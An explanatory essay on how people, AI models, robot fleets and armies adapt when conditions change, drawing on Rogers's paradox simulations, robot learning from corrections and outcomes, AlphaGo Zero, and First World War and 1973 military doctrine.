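Once people recognize that conditions have changed, someone still has to find out what works now. Everyone else can then copy the answer with much less effort. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled a population that learns both by discovery and by copying, and found that copying leaves it no better off in the long run.

### Rogers's model of copying

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, rebuilt the model with 1,000 simulated agents. At any moment one behavior suits the world best, and agents who have it are "adapted". Each step works like this:

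1. With a probability of 1%, the world changes and a different behavior becomes the best one.
2. Some agents learn individually, by trying things out. They succeed 66% of the time, and a 5% cost lowers this to 0.66 × 0.95 = 62.7%.
3. The other agents each copy somebody at random, at no cost. They become adapted if that agent was adapted and the world has not changed since.
4. Adapted agents survive the step with a probability of 0.93, and the rest with a probability of 0.85. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

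If every agent learns individually, the population's average adaptation is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58. The long-run average is still about 0.58 if agents can also copy.

The first copiers do well because most of the agents around them have tested the world themselves, so copying spreads. But then more agents copy other copiers, and fewer look for the new answer each time conditions change. Copying stops spreading once it works no better than individual learning, and by then the population does no better than it did before anyone copied.

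Collins and colleagues then added an AI system that agents can consult without penalty. At each step, the system takes on the average adaptation of the whole population, much as a language model learns from everyone's writing, so it can pass on only what people have already found out. The population's average adaptation stayed the same, even when they made copying other people less reliable or more heavily penalized than asking the AI.

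Agents escaped this result by copying selectively. In the version that worked, an agent copies the AI, checks whether the copied behavior works, and learns individually if it does not. The agent fails only if both attempts fail, so its chance of success is

$$p = 1 - (1-p_{\text{copy}})(1-p_{\text{learn}})$$

If copying works 60% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.373, or about 85%. The population's average adaptation also rose, but by less when the world changed very fast.

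Agents can also be selective about whom they copy. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) found in simulations that favoring successful teachers helps a population keep good strategies that machines discovered. This works only if the teachers succeeded because of their methods. After 1905, European military staffs copied Japan because it had won, although its victories may have been due to collapsing Russian morale.

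Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, works out how much testing a population needs. In Le's version, each fact changes with probability $u$ between one AI model and the next. People who find out a fact for themselves pay a cost $c$ and are always right, so they earn $1-c$. People who ask the model pay nothing and are right a fraction $a$ of the time. People switch to whichever pays more, so $a$ settles at $1-c$. If a share $f$ of the model's training text comes from people who found out for themselves, and the rest is faithful copying, then

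$$a = (1-u)\,[\,f + (1-f)\,a\,] \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $u = 0.05$, about 12% of the text must come from people who found out for themselves. If facts change twice as fast, the share rises to 26%. If people can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and, when it is wrong, find out for themselves, their average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Checking is worthwhile here as long as it costs less than $c(1-c) = 0.21$.

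Le has not tested these predictions on real users, and the strict paradox holds only if everyone finds learning equally hard. When Le let that difficulty vary, the people who found learning hardest gained from having a model to ask. But the importance of easy checking helps explain which adaptations worked in the military and AI cases.

### Stopping and restricting

The cases contain five main ways of adapting.

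| | Speed | What it needs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting or stopping operation | Hours to weeks | Authority to stop, and a safe way to do it | Limited the harm at Michigan and in San Antonio |
| Asking a human | Seconds, if someone is free | A helper who knows more than the machine | Too slow in the blackout, wrong in Austin |
| Gathering corrected examples | At least one round of training | Someone who knows the right action | Helped robots a lot, Lee's drone much less |
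| Learning from outcomes | Days, if trials are cheap | Many safe trials with clear results | Passed human performance in Go and on some robot tasks |
| Rewriting doctrine from front-line reports | Days to months | Honest reports, and freedom to depart from the manual | Worked for Germany in 1916–17 and Israel in 1973 |

Stopping the system was often the fastest response people could rely on, and it didn't require them to know the right answer. Waymo suspended service in San Antonio on the day a flood carried off its car, and Michigan's committee turned off the sepsis alerts within four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient.

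But stopping doesn't produce the right answer either. In one simulation, Collins and colleagues made the AI unavailable whenever it was likely to do worse than individual learning. Agents relied on it much less, but their long-run adaptation did not improve. Waymo paused freeway trips, which gave its engineers time, but its cars drove into closed lanes again afterwards.

Stopping also requires something safe to fall back on. When Michigan's alerts stopped, doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. A robotaxi that stops in the last open lane of a flooded street blocks everyone else. An army under attack can't stop fighting, but it can give up a failing method, as Israeli commanders did after 8 October 1973 when they kept their tanks away from Egyptian infantry.

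### Asking a human

Asking a person works well if the person is free and knows better. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, measure how much there is to gain from choosing the right helper, human or AI. They divide the accuracy of always choosing the best helper for each kind of problem by the accuracy of choosing at random:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{rand}}}$$

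If two helpers face two equally common kinds of problem, and each is right 90% of the time on a different kind and 50% of the time on the other, the ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. If both are right 70% of the time on both kinds, the ratio is 1 and choosing between them does not improve accuracy.

New conditions can push the ratio toward 1, because people who learned from the same past as the machine may be little better prepared for the new situation. When the sepsis software alerted a doctor to a feverish patient in March 2020, the doctor also had little or no experience with COVID-19, but could read the news and order a test, which the software could not. Helpers can also be too busy, as Waymo's remote agents were in the blackout.

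Relying on help also requires knowing which helper to trust. In an experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, people chose poorly among assistants and did better when software guided the choice. The Waymo car in Austin made a similar mistake when it followed a remote agent instead of its own correct decision to wait.

Relying on a helper may also weaken the skills people need when the helper fails. Collins and colleagues ran a simulation in which each lesson from the AI cut an agent's chance of learning individually by a tenth, so that ten lessons would reduce a 62.7% chance of success to about 22%. Even though agents checked what they copied, the population ended up less well adapted than it would have been without this loss of skill. When agents could also learn from people, at a higher penalty, they gradually switched to doing so and stayed well adapted.

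### Collecting corrections

An answer from a remote agent helps one car once, but if engineers train on the corrections, as DAgger does, the whole fleet can benefit. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this with two-armed robots on five tasks, including folding T-shirts, assembling stools and packing phones into boxes. Operators took over when a robot went wrong, and all the robots working on a task contributed to one policy. The average success rate rose from 36.3% with demonstrations alone to 81.0%.

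Six human operators controlling the robots remotely did almost exactly as well, succeeding a little under 81% of the time on average. The match is partly luck, since the policy and the operators differed by more than ten percentage points on one task. Still, a policy trained on human corrections has no obvious way to become much better than the people who supply them.

Corrections can also be too narrow. On the three harder tasks, training on corrections from a single robot sometimes made the policy worse than training on demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which a policy learns the peculiarities of its examples, in this case one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. In 1917, General Wenninger similarly warned German officers that his success at Arras was one division's experience.

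*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that make coffee and fold laundry, gives further reasons why corrections are not enough. Taking control of a moving robot disrupts the task, even experts do it unevenly, and they can't easily correct subtle faults such as slowness. Corrections are most useful for removing large mistakes.

After a concept shift, engineers also have to deal with the old examples. Le tested the effect of outdated knowledge using a small language model and 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. A set share of the people moved between one generation of models and the next. Each new model started from its predecessor's trained settings and learned from text that was 30% current and 70% generated by the predecessor. The table compares how often these models and models trained only on current text named the right city.

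| Share of people who moved each generation | Models that kept earlier training | Current text only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 55% |
| 5% | 55% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 28% | 53% |

When 40% of people moved each generation, the models that kept earlier training gave an outdated city for 21% of people. These models also saw less current text, so the earlier training does not fully explain their errors. But keeping it clearly helped when nothing changed and hurt when much did. Experience may affect an army full of veterans of the last war in the same way.

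### Learning from outcomes

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became better than the human players it learned from. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the company DeepMind first had early versions imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had them play against themselves. Silver (2016) describes the second stage as changing the goal from predicting moves to winning games. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

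The next year, DeepMind left out the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random moves. It learned by repeating three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and predicts the winner.
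2. The network learns to predict the moves that this search preferred and the player who won.
3. The improved network guides a stronger search in the next games.

The network's loss for each position is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The search and the network assign the moves probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\mathbf{p}$, respectively. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is the logarithmic loss of behavior cloning, except that the program copies its own search instead of a human.

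AlphaGo Zero taught itself by playing 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, even though the network remained better at predicting human moves.

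A robot can't start learning from millions of random movements, so engineers usually train it on human demonstrations first. In the method of Amin and colleagues, the robot then practices the task, and each attempt loses one point for every step until it succeeds, or many points if it fails. A second network learns to predict this score, and its predictions show which actions improved the robot's prospects. The engineers train the policy on both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and then use the "good" label to make it produce good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

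The fleet of T-shirt folders improved in a simpler way, with people marking each attempt as a success or a failure and resetting the scene, but no longer correcting the robots' actions. When an attempt failed, the program took about three seconds from shortly before the end, found similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and trained the policy more often on those successful moments. The average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, well above that of the human operators. For phone packing, the hardest task to do quickly, 96 robots contributed. With only eight, the policy became worse than before this training, possibly because there were too few successes to learn from.

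*Learning While Deploying* (2026) also trains a shared policy on a working fleet's results, and criticizes earlier methods for using deployment mainly to collect human corrections. Retraining takes time, but the robots in *VLRLA* (2026) adapt without it by taking their recent attempts and rewards as input. They improved even on some tasks they had not trained on. Adapting this way could be much faster, if a few initial failures are acceptable.

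A mathematical proof can be checked even more strictly than a robot's success or failure. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this check is far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. The next day, two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

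Claude, which had learned from human writing, helped produce a proof that no human had written before. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the result is joint work. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans, but Lean could still check it. The case shows that a system trained on human work can help go beyond it when there is a test of correctness other than human opinion.

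### Why war offers few checks

Most military decisions lack such a check, partly because there are too few trials. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 200 trials of each method to tell one that works 90% of the time from one that works 80% of the time. The German army issued its defensive manual in December 1916, and the first major battle to test it came the following April. A robotaxi company has far more data, but most of it comes from ordinary days.

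The result of a battle can also be hard to interpret. Ludendorff blamed the defeat at Arras on the troops and not the doctrine, but he could not refight the battle with better-trained divisions to check. A Go program can replay a position any number of times, and the rules of Go stay fixed, whereas an enemy in war adapts.

Simulations allow more trials, but they test a policy only against the assumptions built into them. A model trained to win Payne's nuclear games, for example, would have learned to escalate. The simulated traffic in Lu and colleagues' driving tests could not react. They kept each scene to ten seconds, partly because the simulated car could have drifted further from the recording in a longer test.

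Smaller parts of war are easier to check. German artillerymen could test Pulkowsky's method by firing guns on a range. Israeli crews who moved and fired at a Sagger's launch site learned within half a minute whether the missile had missed. Armies adapted quickly in such cases but had much more trouble with questions they couldn't test before a war, such as whether Egypt would start one.

### Rewriting the manual

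An army that has few chances to test its methods can still collect what its units learn. In terms of Rogers's model, front-line units learn by trying methods themselves, and everyone else copies them by following the manual. The manual works best with critical copying, in which troops start from the written method but may depart from it when it fails. German troops on the Somme moved into shell holes before any manual prescribed it, and Israeli crews invented their missile drill without waiting for headquarters. By contrast, Gamelin's high command made itself the only judge of doctrine in 1935, which left French officers less room to experiment.

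Staffs also have to choose which reports to pass on, and Le's experiments with AI training text suggest that choosing the most typical ones is a mistake. Le trained a series of models, each on half of the previous model's output. When that half was the text the previous model had rated most likely, the training text kept 5% of its original coverage of rare words, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random. A headquarters that removes odd reports to keep its manual tidy may likewise lose the first evidence of a new enemy method.

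Once someone has found a solution, software can spread it much faster than a manual can. Waymo installed its school-bus correction in every affected car in less than two weeks, whereas one German division was still issuing orders based on the old tactics almost four months after the new manual appeared. But identical software means that every car makes the same mistake, and the company has to arrange any trial of a better rule and collect the results. The German army's mixture of tactics in 1916 was hard to coordinate, but it let many units test different solutions at once.

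### New errors from quick fixes

A quick fix can create a new problem or solve only the problem that prompted it. The Germans changed their defense in October 1917 and had to reverse the change after casualties rose. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted its cars on faster roads, but they later got stuck on flooded city streets in San Francisco.

Even an unhurried change can interact badly with something that used to work, as the update behind Waymo's school-bus violations did. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing each new version on old situations as well as the one that prompted the change, but they will still miss combinations that nobody thought to test.

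Repeated revision is risky because each version inherits the faults of the one before. Amin and colleagues therefore start every round of training from the original general-purpose model, not the latest revision, and train it on all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting. An army cannot restore an earlier version of itself, and the people who remember why it changed a rule may be dead or in another unit.
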